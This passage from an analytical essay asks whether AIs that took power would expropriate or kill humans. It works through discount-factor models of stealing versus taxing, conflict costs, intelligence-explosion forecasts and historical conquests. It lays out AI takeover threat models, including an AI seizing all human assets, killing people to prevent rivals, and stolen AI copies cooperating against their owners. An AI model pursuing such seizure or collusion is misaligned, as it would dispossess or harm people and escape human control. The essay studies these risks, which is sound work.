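T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, which rearranges to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right-hand side is the extra income the AI gets this year by stealing everything. The left-hand side is the fall in income that follows, discounted by one year.

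Suppose S is 100, T is 30 and s is 5. Then 95δ must be at least 70, so δ must be at least about 0.74. An AI less patient than that would take everything. A human investor that impatient would want a return of about 36% a year, so the AI doesn't need to be very patient. It needs to be much more patient if it can't skim much without driving people away. If T is 10 instead of 30, δ must be at least about 0.95.

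The same condition applies when humans are trapped, either because one AI is far stronger than the rest or because the AIs have agreed not to compete. Thompson calls the milder option taxing in this case, and the AI is in the position of Olson's stationary bandit. The AI's income still falls after it steals everything, but now because humans who have lost everything have little reason to produce much.

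Thompson expects such an AI to be patient because it can have backups and has no natural lifespan. He warns against trying to make AIs safer by giving them short-term goals, since a powerful AI that cared only about the near future would be more likely to take everything. He also suggests that an AI might limit itself, for example with a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, to encourage humans to produce more. But this runs into the commitment problem Olson pointed out, that subjects can never completely trust an autocrat's promises because the autocrat can overrule any judge.

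An AI could also lose power long before it stops existing. In Olson's account, rulers who have no reason to care about the country's future output behave like roving bandits. An AI with a δ of 0.95 and a 30% chance each year of losing control to a newer AI should value next year's taxes at only 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67, of this year's, so with the numbers above it would steal everything.

Rapid growth could have the same effect. If an AI could invest stolen zinc at a return of 40% a year, 1 unit today would be worth 1.4 units next year, which amounts to a δ of about 0.71. Even an AI that cared only about the number of paperclips in a million years might then want all the zinc now. So Thompson's case for patience seems weakest during very fast AI progress, which may also be when AIs first become strong enough to take things.

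Finally, Thompson considers an AI that has a single chance to take, and so has no future taxes to protect. He uses a case from African history to suggest that even this AI might not steal everything. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) studies producers in late precolonial west central Africa who dealt with stronger middlemen. There was no government to stop the middlemen, and violence was a cheaper way for them to get goods than trade. The producers demanded tribute from travelling traders to cover the risk, and they used credit to make trade more attractive than plunder.

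In Thompson's version, humans first decide whether to produce a lot of zinc or just enough for themselves. If they produce a lot, the AI steals it. If they produce very little, the AI has almost nothing to steal, so it can either ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they will make later. Suppose the trade is worth 10 to the AI when the zinc arrives, and ignoring the humans is worth 8. The AI will pay in advance if having to wait reduces the trade's value to it by no more than a fifth. A less patient AI will ignore the humans, who then live at subsistence.

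Under Thompson's own payoffs, humans can do better when the AI has a single chance than when it rules permanently, although he presents the four cases as getting steadily worse for them. A patient AI with one chance pays humans for their zinc, while one that rules them forever taxes them and gives nothing back. The better result also depends on humans using the advance payment before the AI can take it back.

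He concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI too impatient to wait and humans who can't punish it or flee from it. But in every case, humans make something the AI wants.

### Would human work be worth anything?

Thompson argues that even an AI that was better than humans at everything could gain from leaving some work to them, because of comparative advantage. It can be worth buying something you could make faster yourself if your time is worth more elsewhere. Suppose an AI can use an hour to make either 20 units of zinc or designs worth 1,000, while a human can make 1 unit of zinc in that time. The AI is 20 times better at making zinc, but for each unit it makes, it gives up designs worth 50. It does better by sticking to design and leaving the zinc to humans, whom it can then tax.

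This works only if the AI's time is scarce. An AI that can copy itself doesn't have to stop designing to make zinc, because it can run another copy. Making zinc then takes only the chips, machinery and electricity that the extra copy uses. If an hour's use of those is worth 2 to the AI, and the copy makes 20 units in that hour, each unit takes resources worth 0.1. An hour of human work, which makes one unit, is therefore also worth 0.1. If the food, land and energy that keep a human alive for that hour would be worth 0.5 to the AI, it loses 0.4 by keeping the human at work and would do better to use the land for more machines.

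Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides would gain from trade at some price, but a human might not earn enough at that price to live on. Landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted many of their tenants to make room for sheep. The tenants could still farm, but sheep brought in more money from the same land.

Olson argued that hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to keep slaves because captives couldn't produce enough beyond their own needs to make guarding them worthwhile. Slavery was much more common in advanced agricultural societies, where a captive could produce more. If cheap AI workers push the value of human labour back down, a stationary bandit may have no reason to keep humans producing.

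But copies need chips, robots and power, which take time to build. While these are scarce, human labour could be quite valuable. Salib and Goldstein, who analyse the relationship between humans and AIs as a different game, also expect AIs to want human labour. An encompassing interest might therefore protect humans fairly well at first, but less as chips, robots and power become more plentiful.

Even while an AI's incentive to take only part lasts, it protects people's output more than their property. Thompson says his reasoning also covers enslavement. A patient AI that owned humans would give them food, healthcare and education if that made them more productive over time. This would be much better than extermination, but the humans would own nothing, so an AI could behave exactly as the theory predicts and still expropriate everything.

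Thompson also considers an AI that needs no human inputs, and thinks it "would have little reason to steal". That is true if the AI doesn't want anything humans have, but an AI that has no use for miners may still want the mine. He suggests that humans could pay a self-sufficient AI to stop harming them in other ways, such as polluting. But if the AI wanted the money, it could take that too.

### Living off assets

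Assadi told Filan that his own argument allows for humans who are pure rentiers, living only on income from their assets. Thompson's argument doesn't work for these humans, because if an AI took those assets, they would earn just as much.

Suppose humans own assets worth 100 that yield 5 a year, and AIs already do all the work of running them. An AI could tax the yield at 60% and collect 3 a year, or it could seize the assets and collect all 5. No one would work less hard after the seizure, because the owners weren't working in the first place. Here is what each policy would be worth to AIs with different levels of patience, with the zinc producers for comparison:

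| AI's discount factor (δ) | Tax the producers | Take everything from the producers | Tax the rentiers | Take everything from the rentiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 105 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 145 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 3,000 | 595 | 300 | 500 |

A patient AI would tax the producers, but it would take everything from the rentiers however patient it was. For the rentiers, patience raises the value of taxing and of seizing in the same proportion, so it can't change which is better. Changing the tax rate wouldn't alter this either, because any rate below 100% brings in less than 5 a year. An annual tax on the assets themselves would only transfer them more slowly.

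Olson argued that a ruler gains by confiscating an asset when the taxes it would yield during the ruler's time in power are worth less than the asset itself. He used this to explain why rulers who expect a short reign seize assets. But a ruler who expected to reign forever would seize passive assets too, since taxing part of the income is always worth less than owning all of it.

The other protections in Thompson's model don't help rentiers much either. Rentiers have no future work to withhold, so they can't make an AI pay in advance. They could flee, but they couldn't take land with them, and their shares would be worth only as much as the AIs keeping the share register allowed. Some rentiers help the economy grow by saving and investing, but an AI that took their dividends could invest the money itself, probably better.

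Seizing human assets might still reduce production if it alarmed AI owners, as in the next-in-line argument. As a rough guide, Olson's rule implies that if the AIs in charge receive 95% of all income, they should stop taking once the last dollar they seize lowers total income by about $1.05. That threshold is fairly low, so even moderate alarm could protect some human property. But if nobody else is alarmed, taking a rentier's dividend doesn't lower total income, and an encompassing interest gives the AIs no reason to stop.

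### What it costs to take

An AI might also stop because it didn't want any more. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) adapts earlier work on a "jungle economy", where the strong can take anything from the weak without losing anything themselves. Even there, some resources will be left for humans if the AI's ideal amount is less than the total. But that would be luck, and most people who worry about AIs taking things have in mind AIs that always want more.

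For those AIs, the cost of taking matters more. Suppose humans own property worth 100 and an AI takes a fraction x of it. Taking anything leads to some conflict, which costs the AI 80x². The AI is left with

100x − 80x².

The AI gains by taking more as long as each extra bit of property is worth more than what it loses to the extra conflict. This stops being true when 100 = 160x, so the best fraction to take is x = 0.625. The AI then takes 62.5, loses 31.25 to the conflict and comes out 31.25 ahead. If it took all 100, it would lose 80 and come out only 20 ahead. So humans keep 37.5, even though they do no work and the AI is certain to win.

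If we replace the 80 with another number c, the best fraction for the AI to take is 50/c, and when c is below 50 it takes everything. For humans to lose only 10%, as in the war Filan asked Assadi about, c would have to be 500, so taking everything would cost the AI five times what the property was worth. Humans would have to be quite formidable to lose so little if only the cost of conflict protected them.

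The formula also makes each further slice of property harder to take than the last. This is partly plausible, because people would probably give up spare land more readily than their homes, and a small seizure may alarm other AIs less. But suppose all the property is worth 100 to the AI, and the AI would lose 60 in a war however much it takes. Taking everything would leave it 40 ahead and taking half would leave it 10 behind, so it would either take everything or not fight. Losing property might also weaken people's ability to resist, and then the last slice could be the easiest to take. Anderson and McChesney's "raid or trade" model of dealings between American Indians and white settlers also makes the outcome depend on the losses from fighting.

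Assadi told Filan that he didn't have a strong view on how much damage humans could do if AIs tried to take everything, but said they might at least "blow up some stuff that the AIs want on our way out". Filan added that as AIs' possessions become more valuable, it gets easier for humans to destroy something valuable, unless AIs' security also improves.

Assadi and Filan returned to security when discussing whether weak AIs could deter stronger ones by threatening to destroy the data centre they ran on. Assadi argued that breaking computers is much easier than permanently ruining land. Filan expected owners to protect computers more carefully as they became more valuable. Assadi replied that the average effort spent protecting each computer had almost certainly fallen so far. Early computers filled locked rooms, whereas he had dropped his own many times. Filan answered that Assadi's computer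 was relatively unimportant.

Filan's argument seems stronger. People are careless with laptops because laptops are cheap to replace, but the computers running a dominant AI would be guarded more like a bank vault. Humans would also be in a worse position than the weak AIs in the example, which were already inside the data centre, because human saboteurs would have to get past guards and cameras that AIs would probably control. Humans who still owned and staffed some of the data centres could make a much more credible threat than humans who owned only farmland, which an AI could seize more or less intact.

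The cost would fall as AIs grew stronger only if their security improved faster than their wealth grew. Suppose AIs own property worth 1,000, humans own property worth 100, and humans fighting to keep everything could destroy 8% of what the AIs own. The cost is then 80, as in the example, and humans keep 37.5. Now suppose the AIs' wealth grows to 10,000 while human property stays at 100. If better security cuts the share that humans can destroy to 2%, the cost rises to 200 and humans keep 75. If it cuts the share to 0.4%, the cost falls to 40 and the AIs take everything.

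## Would a single AI with no rivals leave humans anything?

The next-in-line argument depends on there being other AIs that might fear being expropriated next, and an encompassing interest depends on humans producing something. An AI that had no rivals and could make everything it needed would have neither reason to hold back. Assadi accepts this, and told Filan that if AI went rapidly from not very capable to almost godlike, and there was only one AI like that, it could "just expropriate everybody else". Giving AIs property rights would do little to prevent it. This possibility is a large part of the risk he thinks would remain even if humans took his advice. He likes a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil to make companies pay punitive damages if they almost cause such a jump, but he also thinks humans might be unlucky and have no chance.

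The AI has to meet both conditions, having no rivals and not needing humans. If it had no rivals but still wanted human miners, it would have the same reason as Olson's stationary bandit to leave people who couldn't escape something to work for. If it didn't need humans but had to deal with other AIs, it might still worry that taking human property would set a precedent. Millions of copies could count as a single AI, as long as each copy was sure that the others would never rob it.

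An AI with no rivals might have a strategic reason to take more. Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence extremely dangerous. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he points out that humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a rival. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them all. A commenter replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to each person, and that this wouldn't take a lot of resources compared with feeding the person. If that's right, the AI would probably confiscate people's data centres and chip factories but wouldn't need to take property such as gardens.

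### How one AI could get far ahead

One AI could leave all the others behind if AIs took over AI research, with each improvement making them better at finding the next. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion, because it could happen without any new chips. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth modelled it using growth economics and found that the outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

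Suppose r is 2, and AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When total research doubles, the software becomes four times as efficient, so the AIs can do four times as much research each month. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but the AIs work four times as fast, so they finish it in half the time. If one doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 6 and the one after that 3. In theory, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Physical limits would stop the process before then, but the software might improve enormously first.

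If r is 0.5, a doubling of research makes the software only about 1.4 times as efficient, and twice the work at 1.4 times the speed takes about 1.4 times as long. The doublings take 12 months, then 17, then 24, and progress keeps slowing down. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months.

Assadi calls the existing estimates of r extremely noisy. They run from 2.5 to 5 for semiconductors and are below 1 for soybean yields. He most trusts an estimate from the chess program Stockfish, because the researchers could count actual changes to its code. It is also the lowest of the software estimates. He guesses there is about a 50% chance that r is above 1 in recent AI research. But that research has had more chips and data every year, while AIs in a software intelligence explosion would have to manage without new chips and produce their own data. He says an AI shut in a room can discover new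 facts about chess but not about geography. In an essay last edited on January 3, 2026, he therefore gives such an explosion only a 5 to 10% chance of happening.

That figure now looks low. From August to October 2026, a team from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, studied research at the AI company Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The twofold estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks,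 and dropping to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Still, the speed-up surprised people who follow this closely. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

A doubled pace doesn't show that r is above 1. When AIs take over work that people used to do, research speeds up whatever r is, and r determines whether the speed-up then sustains itself on a fixed stock of chips. Nobody has tested this, since companies keep buying chips. But the claim that AIs make AI research much faster is a lot harder to dismiss than it was when Assadi wrote.

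Anthropic has a safety threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by July. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on observations of current models.

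Later that month, Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) brought together Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel put Erdil's probability at about 20% and Kokotajlo's at over 50%, while Erdil said 10 to 20% for the next three years. Erdil was the sceptic, yet his estimate for three years was at least as high as Assadi's with no deadline. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, was more worried still. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down.

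### One winner or several

None of these numbers is the probability that there will be a single AI with no rivals. Several companies could go through an intelligence explosion at about the same time, which would produce several superintelligences.

A very fast intelligence explosion could turn a narrow lead into an overwhelming one, while a slower one would probably leave rivals in the race. Erdil described an explosion as something like ten years of progress in six months, which is 20 times the normal speed. At that rate, a developer's two-month lead would equal more than three years of normal progress. At the doubled pace METR found, it would equal only four months.

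Theft could also put the AI in the hands of more than one party, though it would be alarming for other reasons. Christiano told Patel that AI companies' security is too weak to protect a superintelligence, and that China might steal one halfway through an intelligence explosion. The theft might not create rivals, because the thief would be running a copy with the same goals, and the two copies might cooperate better with each other than with either owner.

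Rivals would bring humans both benefits and risks. In a comment on Soares's essay, Christiano argued that conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humans to die after an AI takeover. Growing a few days faster barely changes how much AIs can get in total, but it can decide which of them gets it, so an AI at war may strip the land people live on. A single AI would have no strategic reason to spare humans, but it would give up less by sparing them because it could grow more slowly.

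### Seventy-seven dollars

How little it would cost is a matter of geometry, at least for sunlight. Suppose the AI wants energy and surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To spare Earth, it has to leave a gap for the light to get through. At Earth's distance d, sunlight has spread out over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². The fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth is therefore

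πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d².

Earth's radius, R, is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the sun, d, is about 150 billion metres, so Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sun's output. That is nearly 9,000 times the energy humans now use. If humans kept control of all of it and learned to use it, their share of total wealth would be practically zero, but they could be far wealthier than they are today.

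In 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked with Soares for many years, expressed the fraction as a sum of money. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion, and 4.5 parts in ten billion of that is $77. Some people expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big, which Yudkowsky compares to expecting Arnault to send you $77 because he's so rich. Arnault could easily afford it, but being rich doesn't make him want to send it. Yudkowsky also expects that if an AI were content with a few gigawatts, its developers would be disappointed and build one that goes further.

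Christiano doesn't dispute that a completely indifferent AI would give up nothing for humans, but he argues that sparing them would take so little that almost any other motive would outweigh the loss. He guesses that killing humans would get an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He thinks the AI would lose less from leaving humans sunlight than from delay, because building factories as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and keeping Earth habitable might slow the AI down by about a month. A month would matter very little to an AI that plans to expand through space for billions of years. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt similarly estimates that the delay would lose AIs well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

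Christiano adds that humanity as a whole would spend far more than a trillionth of its resources, or about $100 a year, on helping aliens, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods that most people doubt exist. It would be odd if AIs had no such whims.

Yudkowsky has a good reply to this. If Arnault gave $77 each to random causes until his money ran out, he could fund only about 2.2 billion of them, and there are vastly more possible causes, so an AI would need some reason to single out humans. Christiano thinks it would have one, since humans created the AI, dealt with it and looked like important players for a while. That seems plausible for minds trained on human writing, but it's a better argument that an AI would be interested in humans than that it would be kind to them. Christiano himself notes that an AI might have a tiny preference for humans to die.

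Whether a little concern for people is enough also depends on how much the AI values having more of the other things it wants. Suppose it wants paperclips and cares slightly about people. If each extra paperclip matters less to it the more it has, then once it is vastly rich, even a faint wish to keep humans would outweigh the paperclips it could make with Earth's sunlight. But if every paperclip matters as much as the last, its wealth makes no difference. A gram of steel takes very roughly 20,000 joules to make, so the sunlight reaching Earth could make more than 8 trillion one-gram paperclips a second. An AI willing to give up a billion paperclips to save humanity would therefore give up that sunlight for only about a tenth of a millisecond.

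An AI with no concern for people might still spare them in the hope of a later reward. If it saw a one-in-a-million chance that someone would pay it a thousandth of its wealth for sparing them, the expected payment would be a billionth of its wealth, about twice what it would lose by leaving them their sunlight. The payer might be aliens who like humans. Christiano also suggests that people could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have beaten humanity, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have a reason to be kind. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the records to aliens, but he has little patience with the more exotic versions of the argument.

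Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that AIs that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about a 70% chance that the motive would exist and be strong enough to get people through the AIs' industrial expansion. The motive might not be enough if the AIs were very impatient, never got around to something so unimportant, or were racing one another, though a single AI would not face such a race. He still expects about half of all people to die in a takeover, partly because killing them might help the AIs win, and he puts the chance of extinction at around 25%. One reader who accepted the structure of his argument put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%.

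The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states their conclusion. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that superhuman AI would kill everyone if anyone builds it soon with anything like modern methods. But in his exchange with Christiano, he says it is moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. He expects that such an AI would build an improved imitation of humans, much as people who set out to preserve nature might redesign it so that animals no longer suffered.

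### A gift or a right

Even if Christiano and Greenblatt are right, people could survive without owning anything. Greenblatt notes that an AI with very little concern for humans might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them on computers. He estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, and keeping people only as digital copies perhaps a trillionth. The ways of saving people that use fewer resources also take more of their property, so an AI that cared just enough to keep people alive would have no reason to use up to a thousand times as much to let them keep their land.

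Soares observes that there are still horses, long after cars replaced them, because some people enjoy having them around. Many of these horses live well, but they don't own their paddocks and can't go to court if their owners sell the land. Humans in a comfortable shelter would be in much the same position, and by the definition used here, they would have suffered total expropriation.

A single AI could give people some of the security that comes with property. It could keep a land register and stop one person from stealing another's house. People would then have real property rights against each other, but not against the AI, because it would also run the courts and the police. To give them a right it couldn't withdraw, it would have to create a rival strong enough to stop it, such as a second AI with orders to defend human property.

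That may matter less if the AI never changes its mind. Governments have violated many property rights that looked secure on paper, but an AI with fixed values might leave people's land alone for longer than any constitution has lasted. A commenter on Soares's essay suggested that AIs trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. An AI that was only fond of people might move them somewhere it thought was better for them, while one that respected their boundaries would leave them where they were, with what they had. The commenter allowed that this might shrink to a virtual world in some tiny corner.

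## How much did conquered peoples and obsolete elites keep?

Many conquerors could have taken everything, but most of them took less. Assadi told Filan that total expropriation and genocide are quite rare, even when the conquerors have much better technology. Filan thought that conquest led to mass enslavement fairly often, citing the Romans. When Assadi asked about Gaul, Filan agreed that the Romans surely hadn't taken most of the land and enslaved everybody there. But conquerors can do terrible things without enslaving everybody. Plutarch wrote that Julius Caesar killed a million Gauls and captured another million. He probably exaggerated, but Caesar certainly sold huge numbers of people into slavery.

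### Princes, nobles and taxpayers

Assadi points out that the British did not confiscate all property in India, and that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (Iyer 2010) reports that in 1911 Indian rulers still governed about 45% of India's area and 23% of its population, excluding Burma and Sind. The land under direct British rule was nearly three times as densely populated, and Iyer's results suggest that the British had annexed the places with the best farmland.

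The princes did not fully control the rest either. Britain ran their defence and foreign policy, and many of them paid tribute of up to 28% of their state's revenue. Britain could also depose them. Lord Curzon, viceroy from 1899 to 1905, made fifteen rulers abdicate or temporarily give up their powers.

The British annexed Indian states for a century before they stopped. Of the 269 modern districts that came under direct rule, Iyer counts 176 that the British won by conquest, mostly before 1820. Between 1848 and 1856 they added another 34, only two of them by conquest. They took 12 by accusing the ruler of misrule and 16 under the "doctrine of lapse", by which the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, refused to recognise adopted heirs and annexed any state whose ruler died without a natural heir.

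Then Indian soldiers mutinied in 1857, and many princes sent troops to help the British. Lord Canning, who governed India at the time, compared their states to breakwaters in a storm. Queen Victoria announced in 1858 that Britain wanted no more territory, and after that the British added only one district, in an exchange of land. They had learned that princes were useful and that dispossessing them was dangerous. Nana Sahib, one of the leaders of the revolt, was the adopted son of a ruler who had given up his state in 1818 for a large pension. When the father died, Dalhousie refused to keep paying it.

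Assadi told Filan that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility because this made Mexico easier to run. That's true of part of the family. Cortés gave Moctezuma's daughter, whom the Spanish baptised Isabel, the right to collect tribute and labour from the town of Tacuba, and one of her brothers founded a line of Spanish counts. A commenter on Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* explains that the Spanish at first didn't speak the local languages, so they left native elites in place and used the existing systems of tribute and forced labour.

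Tlaxcala, a city that had fought on the Spanish side, kept its own council and much of its land. But epidemics killed most of the people of central Mexico over the following century, so nobles who lived off tribute lost most of their income whatever the Spanish had promised, and settlers moved onto the empty land.

Assadi's best story is about the Mongols, though he gets some details wrong. He told Filan that, according to *The Secret History of the Mongols*, the Mongols planned to kill all the Chinese and turn the country into pasture, until a Mongol nobleman, Yelü Chucai, suggested taxing the Chinese instead. Yelü Chucai was a Khitan who had served the dynasty that the Mongols were overthrowing, and *The Secret History* doesn't mention him. The story comes from his memorial inscription, whose author had reason to flatter him, and from a later official history.

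In that version, a courtier told Ögedei Khan around 1230 that the people of north China were useless and that their land would be better as pasture. Yelü Chucai replied that taxing them could bring in 500,000 ounces of silver, 80,000 pieces of silk and 400,000 measures of grain a year. Ögedei let him try, and the taxes came in.

If this happened, it closely matches Olson's stationary bandit. The restraint also came very late. A census in 1235 found fewer than 2 million households in north China, where officials had counted more than 7 million a generation earlier, although many of the missing families had fled or become the slaves of Mongol nobles. Taxes also rose above the level Yelü Chucai had set. In 1239 a merchant offered to collect twice as much silver, and Ögedei accepted over Yelü Chucai's objections.

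### Conquest with local help

Kokotajlo draws a darker lesson from the same period of Mexican history. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), he describes three small forces that quickly took control of large parts of the world. Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses and brought down an empire of several million people. Pizarro attacked the larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese troops, captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

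Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, concludes that AIs might not need godlike technology to take over, since a modest advantage in weapons and cunning was enough for the conquistadors. When readers objected that smallpox explained much of the conquistadors' success, he added that such conquests might require a time of chaos, but he withdrew that caveat after reading three long books on the subject. Smallpox and an Inca civil war surely helped Cortés and Pizarro, but Afonso had neither.

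Kokotajlo asks whether a small group can win, while Assadi asks how much the losers keep, so they don't really contradict each other. AIs could win easily and still leave people most of what they own.

Kokotajlo's account suggests that a conqueror's allies might keep something. In his later talk, he describes a military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey you. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and a conqueror who needs that many allies has to offer them something. An AI that took over with human help would presumably make promises too. But Kokotajlo adds that the Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region. One ally, Tlaxcala, did better than most.

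Afonso de Albuquerque wanted the ports that would let Portugal control trade between empires, not the empires themselves. The Portuguese then made merchants buy passes and pay customs duties, and those who paid kept their ships and cargoes. AIs that controlled chip factories or power grids could similarly collect a share of human income without seizing anything else.

### From buying land to seizing it

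After independence, the United States tried to treat the tribes that had fought for Britain as conquered peoples who had forfeited their land. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Indian Wars*, the government couldn't enforce this because the tribes had lost the war only on paper, so it began buying land through treaties.

Assadi contrasts Jefferson's semi-coerced sales with Andrew Jackson's policy of removal, which he considers irrational. But the two policies look more alike in Jefferson's letters. In February 1803 he wrote privately to William Henry Harrison, the governor of Indiana Territory, that he would be glad to see influential Indians run into debt at government trading posts, because they would then give up land to pay. He expected the tribes eventually to become citizens or move west of the Mississippi. If any tribe went to war, he thought the United States should seize all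 its land and drive it across the river as an example to the others. So Jefferson had removal in mind from early on, and promoting farming was a cheaper way to get most of the land.

The Cherokees did nearly everything the plan required of them. By the late 1820s they had modern farms, a written constitution and a newspaper printed partly in their own script. Georgia wanted their land anyway, especially after prospectors found gold on it, and Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but this didn't stop the state. In 1835 a small faction signed a treaty exchanging the land for $5 million and territory in what is now Oklahoma. The elected Cherokee government rejected the treaty, but the Senate ratified it by one vote. In 1838 soldiers forced out about 16,000 people, and by the usual estimate around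 4,000 of them died.

Assadi argues that removal was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because it taught tribes further west not to trust American promises and so made the Indian Wars worse. That is plausible, but the Georgians who wanted removal may still have gained a lot from it, even if the country lost. Georgia gave its citizens the Cherokees' land by lottery. Federal taxpayers paid for the soldiers, and later settlers faced the distrustful tribes. A group of AIs could likewise profit from taking human property even if AIs as a whole lost by it.

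Filan saw another danger in the story. Even if each AI had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humans on its own, the others would have less reason to hold back once one had done it. With 200 such AIs deciding independently, the chance that at least one would start is about 63%. Assadi thought AIs might police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land. Filan replied that it would have been hard for the United States to police President Andrew Jackson.

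In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) tried to explain when settlers bought land and when they seized it. They used tools that economists had developed for studying lawsuits, which often settle because a trial costs both sides money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that settlers want land worth 100. They would win a fight for it 80% of the time, and fighting would cost each side 15. The settlers can expect 80 − 15 = 65 from fighting, so they would pay up to 35 for the land instead. The tribe can expect 20 − 15 = 5, so it would accept anything above 5. Any price between 5 and 35 would leave both sides better off than fighting.

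Now suppose a federal army does the fighting. It wins 95% of the time, and the settlers bear a cost of only 2 because taxpayers elsewhere pay for most of the fighting. The settlers can expect 93 from fighting, so they would pay at most 7 for the land. If negotiating alone would cost them 8, they will call in the army.

Both changes happened as the frontier moved west. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains that eastern tribes were mostly farmers whose neighbours recognised their land rights, whereas the Plains tribes followed the bison, which made it harder to tell who had the right to sell which land. The army also grew, and its officers needed wars to advance their careers. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, the United States signed far more treaties with Indians than it fought battles with them in each decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles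 outnumbered treaties after that. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* dates the end of the peaceful period to about 1830.

Counting treaties makes the early period look more voluntary than it was, because the count includes the treaty that removed the Cherokees. Force can also lower a price without being used. The tribe could hold out for as much as 35 in the first example, but for no more than 7 in the second. Wood (1992) studied the terms of these treaties in *The elasticity of force* and concluded that the government had used its military superiority to pay less for Indian land.

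By this logic, humans would have one advantage over the Plains tribes, because land and share registers make it very clear who owns what. They would also have a disadvantage if AIs could fight while losing very little.

After the wars, the tribes lost most of their remaining land. The Dawes Act of 1887 allowed the government to divide reservations into individual plots, usually of 40 to 160 acres, and sell the "surplus". FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)* gives the usual figures of 138 million acres of Indian land in 1887 and 48 million by 1934. The encyclopedia article *Dawes General Allotment Act* gives 52 million for the later figure, and the National Library of Medicine's *U.S. subdivides reservation land; sells off surplus* puts the loss at more than 86 million acres, which fits the 52 million figure better. The tribes therefore lost between 62% and 65%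 of their land. The usual figures are about right, and the remaining disagreement isn't worth worrying about because the federal Indian Office kept such careless records.

The law at first exempted the Cherokees in their new territory, but Congress extended allotment to them in the 1890s. They then lost most of the land they had received as compensation for earlier losses.

Farrell, Burow and colleagues estimate in *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* that tribes in what is now the contiguous United States lost 98.9% of their land if an area shared by several tribes counts once for each of them, and 93.9% if it counts only once. Of the tribes in their historical records, 42.1% have no recognised land today. The others have an average of 2.6% of their former area, about a quarter of the 10% that Jefferson supposedly thought a farming tribe would need.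 The historical areas are rough, because the researchers counted a whole county whenever a tribe had land in any part of it. Even if this doubled the true area, the loss would still be close to 90%.

The land that tribes kept was also worse in some ways than the land they lost. It is hotter and drier on average and less likely to have oil or gas underneath. In India, too, the British kept the better farmland. When the taker chooses which land to leave, 10% of the area may be worth much less than 10% of the total value.

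### Tasmania

Tasmania is Assadi's example of a rational total expropriation. The British sent about 200 surviving Tasmanians to Flinders Island, off Tasmania's north-east coast, where most of them died within a few years. In his interview with Filan, Assadi said that the British sent the last Tasmanians to a penal colony and that their people are now basically extinct, but he misnamed the island as Baffin Island, which is in the Canadian Arctic.

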